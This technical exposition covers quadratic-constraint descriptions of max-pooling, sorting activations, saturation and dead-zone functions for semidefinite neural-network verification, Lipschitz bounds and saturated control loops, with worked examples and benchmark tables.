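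The argument works because each piece covers a half-space, and a half-space contains v or −v for every v. Each region of a ReLU layer is only one of 2ⁿ orthants, so the same step fails. A Householder activation needs only two conditions, however many entries it has.

The result for MaxMin is the same as for the maximum of two inputs. The smaller input is x₁ + x₂ − y, so any constraint on the two outputs can be rewritten as a constraint on x₁, x₂ and y.

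In practice a layer contains many such groups, and Vahedi Noori and colleagues conjecture that a similar method gives the complete set of constraints for them. The argument by regions carries over, but the conditions are no longer purely semidefinite. For example, with two MaxMin pairs, the product of the two differences between larger and smaller output is nonnegative. In the region x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₃ ≥ x₄ this product equals (x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄), which is negative for many vectors outside that region, so the form is not positive semidefinite. With g groups there are 2^g regions, and in each one the form has to be nonnegative only where the g numbers hᵀv have the right signs. This is a copositive-type condition in g of the coordinates.

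### Pooling in semidefinite verifiers

The original DeepSDP paper covers fully connected networks and leaves other architectures to later work. Its successors have mostly stayed with the ReLU, and few semidefinite verifiers appear to have a dedicated encoding of max-pooling. Brown and colleagues formulate the verification problem only for ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues argue that their framework can handle any component with a quadratic description, and apply it to several architectures, but they test it on fully connected ReLU networks. Anderson and colleagues derive the formulations for the maximum, but their experiments use networks with convolutional and dense ReLU layers and no pooling. Semidefinite programs for Lipschitz constants have gone further, with versions for MaxMin and for GroupSort, which sorts larger groups.

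For tools that support only ReLUs, the available encoding is the tree, which uses three ReLUs for a 2×2 window and eight for a 3×3 window, with linear paths around them. It fits the formulation of Brown and colleagues particularly well. They split each neuron into a positive part, which is the ReLU's output, and a negative part, which is the output minus the input. Both parts must be nonnegative, and their product must be zero. For the ReLU of x₁ − x₂, these parts are the gaps y − x₂ and y − x₁. Their exact version of the problem requires the matrix of products to be a sum of terms vvᵀ in which v has no negative entries. Each point in the average then satisfies the equation on its own, because a sum of nonnegative products can be zero only if every product is zero. This requirement is as hard to check as the original problem, and the semidefinite program that replaces it again allows the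 averaging seen in the example.

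## How much can max-pooling amplify a change in its input?

A Lipschitz bound concerns pairs of inputs to a network, so it depends on how much each layer's output can change when its input changes. For max-pooling, let x and x̃ be two sets of inputs to the same window, with maxima y and ỹ, and write Δxᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ and Δy = y − ỹ.

Suppose no input rises by more than b. Then xᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ + b ≤ ỹ + b for every i, so y ≤ ỹ + b. Suppose also that every input rises by at least a, where a may be negative. The input that used to be the largest is now at least ỹ + a, so y ≥ ỹ + a. The best choices of a and b are the smallest and the largest change, which gives

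min Δxᵢ ≤ Δy ≤ max Δxᵢ.

For example, if the inputs go from (3, 1, 0) to (2, 2.5, 0), they change by −1, 1.5 and 0. The maximum goes from 3 to 2.5, a change of −0.5.

So |Δy| is at most the largest |Δxᵢ|. One square cannot exceed a sum of squares that includes it, and therefore

Δy² ≤ Δx₁² + … + Δx_k².

This incremental quadratic constraint is the norm bound. It implies that the maximum is 1-Lipschitz, so the output never changes by more than the norm of the input change. The two are equal when only the largest input changes and it remains the largest, so no smaller Lipschitz constant is possible.

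### Two inputs

With two inputs, Δy lies between Δx₁ and Δx₂ exactly when

(Δy − Δx₁)(Δy − Δx₂) ≤ 0.

This pair inequality is the slope restriction of a ReLU in shifted form. In the rewriting y = x₂ + r with r = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the factors are Δr − Δ(x₁ − x₂) and Δr. It is stronger than the norm bound, because

Δx₁² + Δx₂² − Δy² = (Δx₁ + Δx₂ − Δy)² − 2(Δy − Δx₁)(Δy − Δx₂),

and neither term on the right can be negative. The norm bound does not imply the pair inequality. If both inputs rise by 1, the norm bound allows the maximum to fall by 1, since 1 ≤ 2, but the product in the pair inequality is then (−2)(−2) = 4.

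For two inputs, no incremental QC is stronger than the pair inequality. For any fixed Δx₁ and Δx₂, if the starting input is x̃ = (t, 0), then Δy moves continuously from Δx₂ to Δx₁ as t goes from very negative to very positive, so every value in between occurs. Because the S-procedure is lossless for a single inequality, every incremental QC for the maximum of two numbers is a nonnegative multiple of the pair inequality plus a nonnegative quadratic form.

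The difference matters in f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) − (x₁ + x₂)/2, which equals |x₁ − x₂|/2 and has Lipschitz constant 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The norm bound gives 1 for the maximum and 0.707 for the mean, or 1.707 in total. A semidefinite program that contains only the norm bound cannot do better, because it allows Δx = (0.707, 0.707) with Δy = −1, which changes f by −1.707. With the pair inequality, let m = (Δx₁ + Δx₂)/2. Then

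½(Δx₁² + Δx₂²) − Δf² = m² − (Δy − Δx₁)(Δy − Δx₂) ≥ 0,

which gives the exact constant.

### Larger windows

The pair inequality can fail when there is a third input. Suppose x₃ is the largest input throughout and only x₃ changes, by 3. Then Δx₁ = Δx₂ = 0 and Δy = 3, so the product (Δy − Δx₁)(Δy − Δx₂) is 9, which is positive and violates the inequality.

We can use the gaps sᵢ = Δy − Δxᵢ instead. Since Δy lies between the smallest and largest change, the gaps cannot all be positive or all be negative. Suppose their sum is positive; if it is negative, reverse all the signs. At least one gap is zero or negative, so the sum is at most the sum of the positive gaps, and there are at most k − 1 of those. The square of a sum of n numbers is at most n times the sum of their squares, so

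(s₁ + … + s_k)² ≤ (k − 1)(s₁² + … + s_k²).

This is Samuelson's inequality again, now for differences. If m is the mean of the Δxᵢ, it reads

(Δy − m)² ≤ ((k − 1)/k) Σ (Δxᵢ − m)².

For k = 2 it is the pair inequality. For every k it implies the norm bound, as we can see by setting D = Δy − m and V = Σ(Δxᵢ − m)²:

ΣΔxᵢ² − Δy² = (V − kD²/(k − 1)) + (k − 1)(m − D/(k − 1))².

The function "maximum minus mean" shows the effect for the usual window sizes. A network computes this function when it subtracts an average-pooling branch from a max-pooling branch.

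| Inputs in the window | Norm bound | Samuelson's inequality | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 4 (2×2) | 1.5 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| 9 (3×3) | 1.333 | 0.943 | 0.943 |

As before, Samuelson's inequality alone is not a complete description for three or more inputs, and weighting the gaps fixes this. For example, if the inputs change by (1, 1, −2), the maximum can rise by at most 1, but the inequality allows a rise of 2. Together, the inequalities for all positive weights exclude exactly the cases in which the gaps all have the same sign.

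### Sorting layers

Constraints for sorting lead to the same inequality. GroupSort is an activation that divides a layer's inputs into groups and sorts each group, and MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, introduce a program called GLipSDP that covers both. For one group with sorted output y, it uses

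λ(‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖²) + γ((ΣΔxᵢ)² − (ΣΔyᵢ)²) ≥ 0,

where λ is nonnegative and γ may have either sign.

The λ term expresses that sorting is 1-Lipschitz. Sorting x and x̃ preserves their norms and cannot lower their inner product, because it pairs large entries with large ones. Since ‖x − x̃‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x̃‖² − 2xᵀx̃, the distance cannot grow. The γ term is always zero because sorting preserves the sum of a vector's entries.

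If we feed u and −u into MaxMin and add the two outputs, the result is always 0. A program that uses only the fact that sorting is 1-Lipschitz gives a bound of 2, because the weights before and after the layer each have norm √2. The γ term adds the constraint that the change in the output sum equals the change in the input sum up to sign. The input sum is always 0 here, so the bound drops to 0.

GLipSDP's constraint simplifies a lemma from *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* by setting two of its multiplier matrices to zero. This can lose information, because two sums can have equal squares without being equal. Take "maximum minus mean" for two inputs again, with the maximum as the larger output of MaxMin. The change Δx = (−3, −1) with Δy = (3, 1) satisfies the constraint, although the sums are −4 and 4. It changes the function by 5 for an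 input change of length √10, a factor of 1.581. Using only the 1-Lipschitz property of MaxMin gives a bound of 1.707. Adding the equation ΣΔyᵢ = ΣΔxᵢ to the program, multiplied by ΣΔxᵢ and by ΣΔyᵢ, gives the exact value, 0.707.

For max-pooling itself, GLipSDP uses only the norm bound. The sorting constraints carry over in a few lines, because the maximum of a window is the largest entry of the sorted window. Let z hold the other k − 1 sorted entries. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz, so Δy² + ‖Δz‖² ≤ ΣΔxᵢ². It preserves the sum, so the entries of Δz add up to ΣΔxᵢ − Δy, and k − 1 numbers with a given sum have squares that total at least that sum squared, divided by k − 1. Hence

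Δy² + (ΣΔxᵢ − Δy)²/(k − 1) ≤ ΣΔxᵢ²,

which rearranges to Samuelson's inequality.

A tree of pairwise maxima works the same way. At each node, the larger and smaller numbers have the same sum as the two inputs, and by the pair inequality, the sum of their squared changes is no larger than that of the inputs. So the slope restrictions of the ReLUs in the tree already imply Samuelson's inequality. A tool that handles ReLUs with linear paths around them can therefore use the stronger constraint without new theory, though the tree adds extra variables.

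### One multiplier per channel

A convolutional layer produces several channels. Each channel is a version of the signal that a different filter has processed, and max-pooling treats each one separately. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, give each channel j a nonnegative multiplier σⱼ and add up the norm bounds:

Σⱼ σⱼ(Σₜ Δxⱼₜ² − Δyⱼ²) ≥ 0,

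where t runs over the positions in the window. The same σⱼ applies to every window along the signal.

Average pooling satisfies a similar constraint with more freedom. The mean of ℓ numbers has Lipschitz constant 1/√ℓ, and for any positive semidefinite matrix T,

(1/ℓ) Σₜ ΔxₜᵀTΔxₜ − ΔyᵀTΔy ≥ 0,

where xₜ and y are now vectors with one entry per channel. The entries of T off the diagonal relate different channels to each other. To prove the inequality, write T = LᵀL. Averaging is linear, so multiplying the channels by L before pooling gives the same result as multiplying them afterwards. We can therefore apply the constraint for single channels to the new channels Lx.

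Taking a maximum does not commute with L. Suppose channel 1 goes from (5, 0) to (6, 0) and channel 2 from (0, 5) to (1, 5). Both channels change by (1, 0), so their difference does not change at either position. But the maximum of channel 1 rises from 5 to 6, while that of channel 2 stays at 5. With T = (1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1), which measures the difference between the channels, the constraint would require 0 ≥ 1. Constraints on pairs of neurons fail in LipSDP for the same reason, because a given change can have different effects at different starting points. Max-pooling therefore needs a diagonal matrix of multipliers. Pauli and colleagues connect this with Vishwesh Kulkarni and Michael Safonov's 2002 result that only linear operations preserve this kind of incremental positivity.

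### What the diagonal matrix costs

GLipSDP splits a network into layers and assigns a symmetric matrix X to each boundary between them. The quadratic form ΔxᵀXΔx measures the size of a change at that boundary, and GLipSDP requires that no layer increase this size. The matrix is ρ²I at the network's input and I at its output, so chaining the requirements gives ‖Δoutput‖² ≤ ρ²‖Δinput‖². For fully connected networks, Pauli and colleagues prove that the splitting does not loosen the bound, which equals LipSDP's.

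The changes with ΔxᵀXΔx ≤ 1 fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. Its long axes are the directions in which a change has little effect later in the network. If X is diagonal, the axes line up with the channels, so X can represent how much each channel matters but not which combination of channels matters most. A full matrix can represent both because it can tilt the ellipse.

A small network from Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, shows how much that can cost. Its two hidden neurons compute tanh(−u − 1) and tanh(−u + 1), and its output is the second minus the first, minus 0.5. The function approximates a cosine. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The layer-by-layer inequalities prove a bound of 1, with

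X = rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

after the hidden layer. This matrix measures only the difference between the two neurons, which is all the output depends on.

Now suppose there is a max-pooling layer between the hidden layer and the output. The network applies both neurons to each of two input numbers, u₁ and u₂, and takes the maximum in each channel. Both neurons decrease as u grows, so both maxima come from the smaller input. The new network is therefore the old one applied to min(u₁, u₂), and its Lipschitz constant is still at most 1.

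The matrix X must now be diagonal, with entries a and b. To bound the change in the output, X must satisfy aΔy₁² + bΔy₂² ≥ (Δy₂ − Δy₁)² for all Δy, which requires 1/a + 1/b ≤ 1. Each neuron can change as much as its input does, so ρ² must be at least a + b. The smallest possible ρ² is 4, at a = b = 2, so the bound is again 2, the same as the product of the norms. With average pooling in the same position, X can still be a full matrix, and the bound is 1/√2.

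The stronger pair and Samuelson inequalities would not fix this. If X is diagonal and the same at every position in the window, changing one input is enough to make the norm bound an equality, so no tighter constraint can relax the requirement on X. These inequalities help when the program accounts for how the inputs in a window change together. For example, max(u, −u) is |u|. The norm bound gives it a Lipschitz constant of √2, whereas the pair inequality, (Δy − Δu)(Δy + Δu) ≤ 0, gives the exact value of 1. The inequalities also help in networks with branches, such as one that computes the difference between max-pooling and average pooling.

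### Overlapping windows

So far each input has belonged to one window. This holds when the stride, the distance between neighbouring windows, equals the window size. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, uses windows larger than their stride, so they overlap.

With 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, neighbouring windows share a row or a column of pixels, and a pixel where a shared row meets a shared column enters four windows. Adding the norm bounds of all windows counts that pixel four times, which gives

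Σ_w Δy_w² ≤ 4 Σᵢ Δxᵢ²,

where w runs over the windows. The Lipschitz constant of the layer is therefore at most 2. It is exactly 2, because if the shared pixel is the largest in all four windows and rises by 1, four outputs rise by 1, and the length of the output change is √4. In general, windows of width r with stride s give a factor of √⌈r/s⌉ for each dimension of the signal, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 3×3 window with stride 1 gives 3.

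The layer's Lipschitz constant μ goes directly into the bound. In GLipSDP, the multiplier for each channel before pooling must be at least μ² times the multiplier after it. LipKernel also allows overlapping windows and scales the matrix by μ². Three such layers with μ = 2 can raise a network's bound by a factor of 8, although the worst case is unlikely to occur in all of them at once.

The factor 4 is larger than necessary for most pixels. With 3×3 windows and stride 2, a quarter of the pixels are in four windows, half are in two and a quarter are in one, so the average is 2.25. A program with a separate multiplier for each pixel could use these counts. GLipSDP and LipKernel use the same matrix at every pixel, which keeps the size of the program independent of the size of the image but applies the largest count, 4, to every pixel.

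Overlap between pooling windows doesn't affect the amplification factor if we measure changes by their largest absolute entry instead of by their length. Each output changes by no more than the largest input change in its window, so the factor is 1 for any stride.

### Bounds for networks with pooling

The 1D study of 2022 introduced the pooling constraints, but its experiments do not isolate their effect. The first test used three convolutional layers with random kernels of size 3 and no pooling. LipSDP gave tighter bounds than the new program on short signals, but its computing time rose steeply with signal length. The new program's size does not depend on signal length, and Pauli and colleagues report that it outperformed the version of LipSDP with one multiplier per layer for signals longer than 15 samples. On six deeper networks with different channel sizes, the new program's bounds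 were clearly below the product of the norms and comparable to LipSDP's, with far less computation.

The study of general architectures includes two trained ReLU networks with max-pooling, both with non-overlapping 2×2 windows:

- LeNet-5, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 to 57.1% accuracy. It has two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and three fully connected layers.
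- C-R18, trained on the MNIST digits to 96.5% accuracy. It has one convolutional layer followed by max-pooling, then eight residual blocks (pairs of convolutional layers with a path around them), average pooling and a final fully connected layer.

GLipSDP analyses the whole network in one semidefinite program. Two baselines, one using LipSDP and the other GLipSDP, split the network into pieces, bound the Lipschitz constant of each piece and multiply the bounds. The LipSDP baseline has to split the network at every pooling layer because LipSDP has no constraint for pooling. All the programs ran on a laptop with 32 GB of memory.

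| Network | GLipSDP, whole | LipSDP, in pieces | GLipSDP, in pieces | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 82.2 (108 s) | 99.8 (19 s) | 107.7 (114 s) | 109.5 |
| C-R18, MNIST | 101.4 (89 s) | not available | 176.3 (37 s) | 343.1 |

On LeNet-5, the whole-network bound is 25% below the product of the norms and 18% below the best bound computed in pieces. LipSDP treats convolutions more accurately than GLipSDP because it writes each one out as a full weight matrix and doesn't have to use the same matrix for all pixels. Pauli and colleagues give this as the reason LipSDP in pieces did better than GLipSDP in pieces. The whole-network program gave a lower bound than either, even with GLipSDP's restriction. So even a diagonal matrix, which has only one number per channel, carries useful information through a pooling layer.

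On C-R18, the whole-network bound is less than a third of the product of the norms. It may still be far too high, because the largest amplification the study found by experiment was 15.3. For a residual network of the same depth with only fully connected layers, the bound was 13.6 and the experimental value 13.3. C-R18 differs from that network in its convolutions and in both kinds of pooling, so any of these could explain the gap between its bound and its experimental value. The experimental search could also be responsible, since it can miss the worst input. One way to test the effect of max-pooling would be to replace it with average pooling in C-R18, retrain the network and compare the gaps.

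LipKernel addresses the reverse task, training a network to meet a bound that the user sets in advance. Its formulas turn unconstrained variables into layer weights that always satisfy the layer's matrix inequality, so ordinary gradient-based training works. A convolution, its activation and a pooling layer form one unit, and the matrix X at the unit's output must be diagonal if the unit uses max-pooling. In the cosine example, two layers of norm 1 fit the curve visibly worse than the layers of norm √2 that the matrix inequalities permit.

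The trained network uses ordinary convolutions. Pauli and colleagues report that it runs orders of magnitude faster than networks with guaranteed bounds that compute their convolutions with Fourier transforms. The speedup comes from the convolutions, not the pooling. But the diagonal restriction now applies during training, so it limits the functions the network can learn at a given bound instead of loosening a bound computed afterwards.

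## How are saturation and the dead-zone described by quadratic constraints?

The graph of saturation has three straight pieces, on the lines y = −1, y = v and y = 1, while that of a leaky ReLU has two. The output y is always the middle value of −1, v and 1. The equation that places y on one of the three lines, (y + 1)(y − v)(y − 1) = 0, is cubic, so a quadratic description has to use inequalities.

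### Why engineers split off the dead-zone

An actuator is the part of a control system that acts on the world, such as a motor or a valve, and every actuator has a limit. Suppose the state x of a system changes in each time step to x⁺ = Ax + B sat(u), and the controller issues the command u = Kx. The designer chooses K so that the system without limits, x⁺ = (A + BK)x, returns to rest. Since sat(u) = u − dz(u), the system with limits is

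x⁺ = (A + BK)x − B dz(Kx).

The linear part is now the system the designer intended, and the dead-zone is a correction that is zero while the commands stay within the limits. Seuret and Tarbouriech (2023) start from this form in *Robust data-driven control design for linear systems subject to input saturations*.

Take x⁺ = 1.2x + sat(u) with u = −0.7x, where sat limits u to between −1 and 1. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. For |x| up to about 1.43, the actuator can follow the command, and the state halves in each step. At x = 4 the command is −2.8, but the actuator delivers only −1, so the next state is 3.8. At x = 6 the next state is 6.2, and the state keeps growing. The state converges to zero only if it starts with |x| < 5. More generally, Seuret and Tarbouriech note that if the uncontrolled system grows exponentially, no saturated controller can bring every starting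 state back to zero.

### The sign convention

Here dz(v) = v − sat(v), so dz(1.7) = 0.7. Seuret and Tarbouriech define φ(u) = sat(u) − u instead, as does *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025). With this definition, φ(1.7) = −0.7 and the loop becomes (A + BK)x + Bφ(Kx). The sector condition is then φ(φ + v) ≤ 0, which *Design of saturated boundary control for hyperbolic systems with in-domain disturbances* (2022) uses. In *Robust Zonotopic Control*, Tabouri, Larsen and Schilling (2026) define φ with the same sign as dz here, so their condition is φ(φ − v) ≤ 0.

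Mixing the conventions makes a proof unsound. If φ(1.7) = −0.7, then φ(φ − v) = (−0.7)(−2.4) = 1.68, which is positive, so using the other convention's inequality, φ(φ − v) ≤ 0, excludes a true input-output pair. Substituting v = 1.7 into a formula quickly shows which convention it follows.

### The sector [0, 1]

The ratio sat(v)/v is 1 for |v| ≤ 1 and 1/|v| beyond that, so it lies between 0 and 1. The ratio dz(v)/v is 1 minus this number and lies in the same range. Both functions are therefore in the sector [0, 1]. The two sector conditions are in fact one inequality. With y = sat(v) and w = dz(v) = v − y, both y(y − v) ≤ 0 and w(w − v) ≤ 0 reduce to

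yw ≥ 0,

which means that the part the actuator delivers and the part it cuts off never have opposite signs. Including both conditions in a program adds nothing.

The graphs of saturation and the dead-zone both consist of pieces with slope 0 or 1, so every chord has a slope between 0 and 1. Both functions satisfy the same incremental constraint, ΔyΔw ≥ 0.

The sector constraint allows many outputs that a saturating actuator cannot produce. At v = 5 it allows any y from 0 to 5, although the true output is 1. Adding the constraint 1 − y² ≥ 0 narrows this range to 0 to 1. At v = 0.5 the sector allows any y from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0.5. The sector also includes a failed actuator, with y = 0 for every v. A stability proof that uses only the sector would therefore also apply to the uncontrolled system, so no such proof exists if that system is unstable.

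With several saturations we can also use symmetry. Since sat(−v) = −sat(v), the point (−vⱼ, −yⱼ) lies on the graph whenever (vⱼ, yⱼ) does. Applying the slope restriction to the chord from that point to (vᵢ, yᵢ) gives

(yᵢ + yⱼ)(vᵢ + vⱼ − yᵢ − yⱼ) ≥ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues cite earlier control papers that derive constraints of this type for odd functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. The sum sat(v) + sat(−v) is always 0, and this type of constraint proves it. The two inputs add up to 0, so the inequality becomes −(y₁ + y₂)² ≥ 0, which forces y₁ + y₂ = 0. The sectors and the ordinary slope inequality don't prove this, because they also allow y₁ = v and y₂ = 0.

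### Tighter sectors on a known range

Suppose we know that |v| ≤ c for some c ≥ 1. Then sat(v)/v is at least 1/c, so saturation lies in the sector [1/c, 1] and the dead-zone in [0, 1 − 1/c]. For c = 2 the sectors are [0.5, 1] and [0, 0.5]. At v = 1, where the true output is 1, the sector now allows outputs from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. The two conditions are again the same inequality,

(y − v/c)(v − y) ≥ 0.

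Fazlyab and colleagues use such local sectors for the hyperbolic tangent. When the interval contains 0, they take the smaller of the output-to-input ratios at its two ends as the lower slope. The same rule works for saturation, so on [−1, 4] the lower slope is 1/4. If the whole interval lies beyond a limit, the output is constant, and on [1.5, 4], for example, we can replace it with 1. If the interval lies inside [−1, 1], we can replace the output with v.

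The range does not improve the slope restriction. On [−2, 2] the chord from v = 1 to v = 2 still has slope 0, so c does not tighten a Lipschitz bound for a layer of saturations.

In a feed-forward network, c comes from the pre-activation bounds. In a feedback loop, the command satisfies |v| ≤ c only if the state also stays in range, so the proof has to establish both together. In the scalar example, when |v| ≤ c the actuator delivers a fraction θ of the command, with θ between 1/c and 1, so x⁺ = (1.2 − 0.7θ)x. The state shrinks whenever θ > 2/7, which holds if c < 3.5, or |x| < 5. Each step then makes |x| smaller, so the next command is also in range. The local sector recovers the whole set of starting states from which this system returns to rest, whereas the sector [0, 1] can't prove convergence from any nonzero state.

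### An exact description

Three inequalities describe the graph completely:

(v − y)(y − 1) ≥ 0, (v − y)(y + 1) ≥ 0, y² ≤ 1.

*Beyond Ellipsoids* (Karam, Fiacchini and Tacchi-Bénard, 2026) proves this for a vector of saturated inputs. The last inequality restricts y to [−1, 1], which leaves three cases.

- If y = 1, the inequality with y + 1 becomes 2(v − 1) ≥ 0, so v ≥ 1.
- If y = −1, the inequality with y − 1 becomes −2(v + 1) ≥ 0, so v ≤ −1.
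- If −1 < y < 1, then y − 1 is negative and y + 1 is positive. The two products require v − y ≤ 0 and v − y ≥ 0, so y = v.

In each case y = sat(v). Conversely, suppose y = sat(v). If |v| ≤ 1, then v − y = 0 and both products are 0. If v > 1, then y = 1 and the products are 0 and 2(v − 1). If v < −1, then y = −1 and the products are −2(v + 1) and 0. Both products are therefore nonnegative in every case.

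The condition y² ≤ 1 is necessary. Without it, the point v = 5, y = 3 would satisfy both product constraints, since the products there are 4 and 8.

Karam and colleagues chose this description over an equally exact alternative that lists the regions in which each actuator is at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between. With m actuators, there are 3ᵐ regions but only 3m inequalities, so ten actuators give 59,049 regions and 30 inequalities.

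For other limits l and u, the inequalities become (v − y)(y − l) ≥ 0, (v − y)(y − u) ≥ 0 and (y − l)(u − y) ≥ 0. The neural network activation function hard tanh clips its input to [−1, 1], so it is the saturation function itself. Another activation function, ReLU6, clips its input to [0, 6], so its inequalities are (v − y)y ≥ 0, (v − y)(y − 6) ≥ 0 and y(6 − y) ≥ 0. ReLU6 equals 3 + 3·sat((v − 3)/3), so every result for saturation applies to it after shifting and rescaling.

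### The same graph from an optimisation problem

Saturation returns the point of [−1, 1] that is closest to v. In other words, sat(v) is the y that minimises ½(y − v)² subject to −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. The Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which characterise the solution of such a problem, introduce one nonnegative number for each limit. Each number can be positive only when y is at its limit:

v − y = p − q, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p(1 − y) = 0, q(1 + y) = 0, −1 ≤ y ≤ 1.

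Here p is the amount by which v exceeds 1, and q is the amount by which v falls below −1. The dead-zone is their difference. The exact description follows by substitution:

(v − y)(y + 1) = p(y + 1) ≥ 0 and (v − y)(y − 1) = q(1 − y) ≥ 0.

Geometrically, y is the point in [−1, 1] closest to v, so moving from y towards any other point s in the interval cannot bring us closer to v. Therefore (v − y)(y − s) ≥ 0 for every s in [−1, 1], which is the generalized sector condition. Setting s to 1 and −1 gives the two products, and s = 0 gives the sector [0, 1]. Control engineers also let s depend on the state.

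Primbs and Gianelli (2001), in *Kuhn-Tucker-based stability conditions for systems with saturation*, derived linear and quadratic constraints for saturation from the Kuhn-Tucker conditions. They then used the S-procedure to test whether a given energy function decreases by solving linear matrix inequalities. Their method also handles the dead-zone and other piecewise linear functions. Clipping a single number is the simplest example of solving a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Li, Heath and Lennox apply the same conditions to feedback loops whose nonlinear element is the solution of a quadratic program.

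*Stability and Performance Verification of Optimization-based Controllers* (2015) extends the idea to controllers and limits described by polynomials, and warns that the result depends on how we write the limits. For example, (1 − y²)³ ≥ 0 also describes [−1, 1], but the derivative of (1 − y²)³ is zero at y = ±1, so the limit's term vanishes from the optimality condition there. The conditions then have no solution for v = 2, and a verifier that relied on them would ignore every command beyond the limit.

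### Exactness and tightness

As with the leaky ReLU, an exact description can still give a loose bound. Let |v| ≤ 2, which enters the program as v² ≤ 4. We compare the largest y that each description allows at v = 0, where the true output is 0.

| Description | Largest y at v = 0 |
|---|---|
| Sector [0, 1] and y² ≤ 1 | 0.866 |
| The three exact inequalities | 0.600 |
| Two ReLUs with one triangle each | 0.500 |
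| Sector [½, 1] and y² ≤ 1 | 0.333 |
| Best concave bound | 0.333 |

The exact inequalities allow 0.6 because the points (2, 1.4) and (−2, −0.2) satisfy all of them on average, although neither point is on the graph. The local sector with y² ≤ 1 is not exact, since it allows outputs from 0.5 to 1 at v = 1, but it gives the best possible bound through the identity

1 + 2v − 3y = ½(1 − y²) + 4(y − v/2)(v − y) + ½(1 + 2v − 3y)².

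The right side has no negative terms, so y ≤ (1 + 2v)/3. This is the line from the graph's left end (−2, −1) to its corner (1, 1), and no concave upper bound can lie below it. For general c, the same two constraints give the bound (c − 1)/(c + 1) at v = 0, which is also the best possible.

The difference is greater in stability proofs, which usually show that a quadratic energy function decreases at each step. This claim has no constant or linear terms and holds with equality at rest, where v = y = 0, so any constraint with slack there must have multiplier zero. This removes both 1 − y² ≥ 0 and c² − v² ≥ 0. The other two inequalities contain the linear terms −(v − y) and +(v − y), which cancel only if their multipliers are equal. With equal multipliers, the two inequalities add up to a multiple of y(v − y) ≥ 0. The exact description therefore proves no more than the sector [0, 1], and it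 proves nothing in the scalar example. The local sector has no constant or linear terms, so it is not weakened in this way.

Multipliers that vary with v avoid this problem. The weights (c + v)/(2c) and (c − v)/(2c) are nonnegative on the range, and they turn the two exact products into the local sector:

((c + v)/(2c))(v − y)(y − 1) + ((c − v)/(2c))(v − y)(y + 1) = (v − y)(y − v/c).

Sum-of-squares programs can search for polynomial multipliers, so they suit the exact description. Karam and colleagues use such a program for systems with random disturbances. Their condition allows the energy function to rise by a constant, so it can keep the limit y² ≤ 1.

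### Rewriting saturation with ReLUs

A tool that accepts only ReLUs can use the parallel form

sat(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) builds a controller this way from two hidden ReLU units, with output u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1). The reversed signs make the output −sat(1.5x), which pushes the state back towards zero.

The two clipping layers of Fazlyab and colleagues are nested instead. For limits of −1 and 1 they compute

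a = ReLU(v + 1), b = ReLU(2 − a), sat(v) = 1 − b.

The ReLU that computes a enforces the lower limit, and the one that computes b enforces the upper limit. For v = −3 we get a = 0, b = 2 and an output of −1.

Both forms add two variables and six constraints per saturation, while the direct description adds one variable and three constraints. For ten actuators, the matrix inequality grows by 20 rows instead of 10.

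The ReLU forms also need constraints that link their two neurons, or the program loses track of the limits. In the parallel form, let v average 0 and have mean square m². The single-neuron conditions then allow an average output of m/2 − 1, which has no upper limit as m grows. The slope inequality between the two neurons repairs this. Their inputs differ by 2 and their outputs by y + 1, so the inequality reads

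(y + 1)(2 − (y + 1)) = 1 − y² ≥ 0,

which is exactly the limit in the direct description. In the nested form, y ≤ 1 follows from b ≥ 0. For y ≥ −1 the program can use the product ab ≥ 0, because b² = 2b − ab then gives b² ≤ 2b, and so b ≤ 2. Finite pre-activation bounds also limit the output, though not always to [−1, 1].

### A clipped network controller

Fazlyab and colleagues used the nested form to check a network that imitates model predictive control. At every step, model predictive control solves an optimisation problem to plan several moves ahead, then applies only the first. A network trained to reproduce its decisions avoids this computation but may violate the limits that the optimisation enforces, so the researchers clip the network's output to the allowed range.

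The system has two states and one input:

x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ + 1.2x₂ + u, x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + 0.5u,

with |u| ≤ 1 and both states between −5 and 5. Without control it is unstable. They solved the planning problem at 6,284 random states and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, on the results. Clipping adds two ReLUs to these 48.

The aim was to find an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. The candidates were squares ‖x‖∞ ≤ ε, where both state variables are at most ε in magnitude. For each square, semidefinite programs, one per side of a polygon, gave a polygon that contains every possible next state. If the polygon fits inside the square, the square is invariant. The largest invariant square found was ‖x‖∞ ≤ 0.65.

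This is much smaller than the limit of 5, but no controller could keep the state in a much larger square. At the corner x₁ = x₂ = ε, the next x₁ is 2.4ε + u. Staying in the square requires this to be at most ε, so u ≤ −1.4ε. Since u cannot go below −1, ε is at most 5/7 ≈ 0.714, which the linear controller u = −0.5x₁ − 0.9x₂ reaches. The certified square is 91% as wide as the largest possible one, so requiring a square limits the result far more than the relaxation does. Sets of other shapes could be larger. Invariance guarantees only that the state stays in the square, and the state might never settle at zero.

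### Constraints fitted to samples

Khalife and colleagues apply their fitting method to saturation on the range [−5, 5]. They fit candidate quadratics on two overlapping stretches of the graph: [−5, −1.2], where the output is constant, and [−1.5, −0.5], which contains the corner. Because saturation is an odd function, reflecting the results through the origin gives the constraints for the other half. The final list has five constraints, including 1 − y² ≥ 0. The constraints have sum-of-squares certificates, and the proof assistant Rocq verifies them independently.

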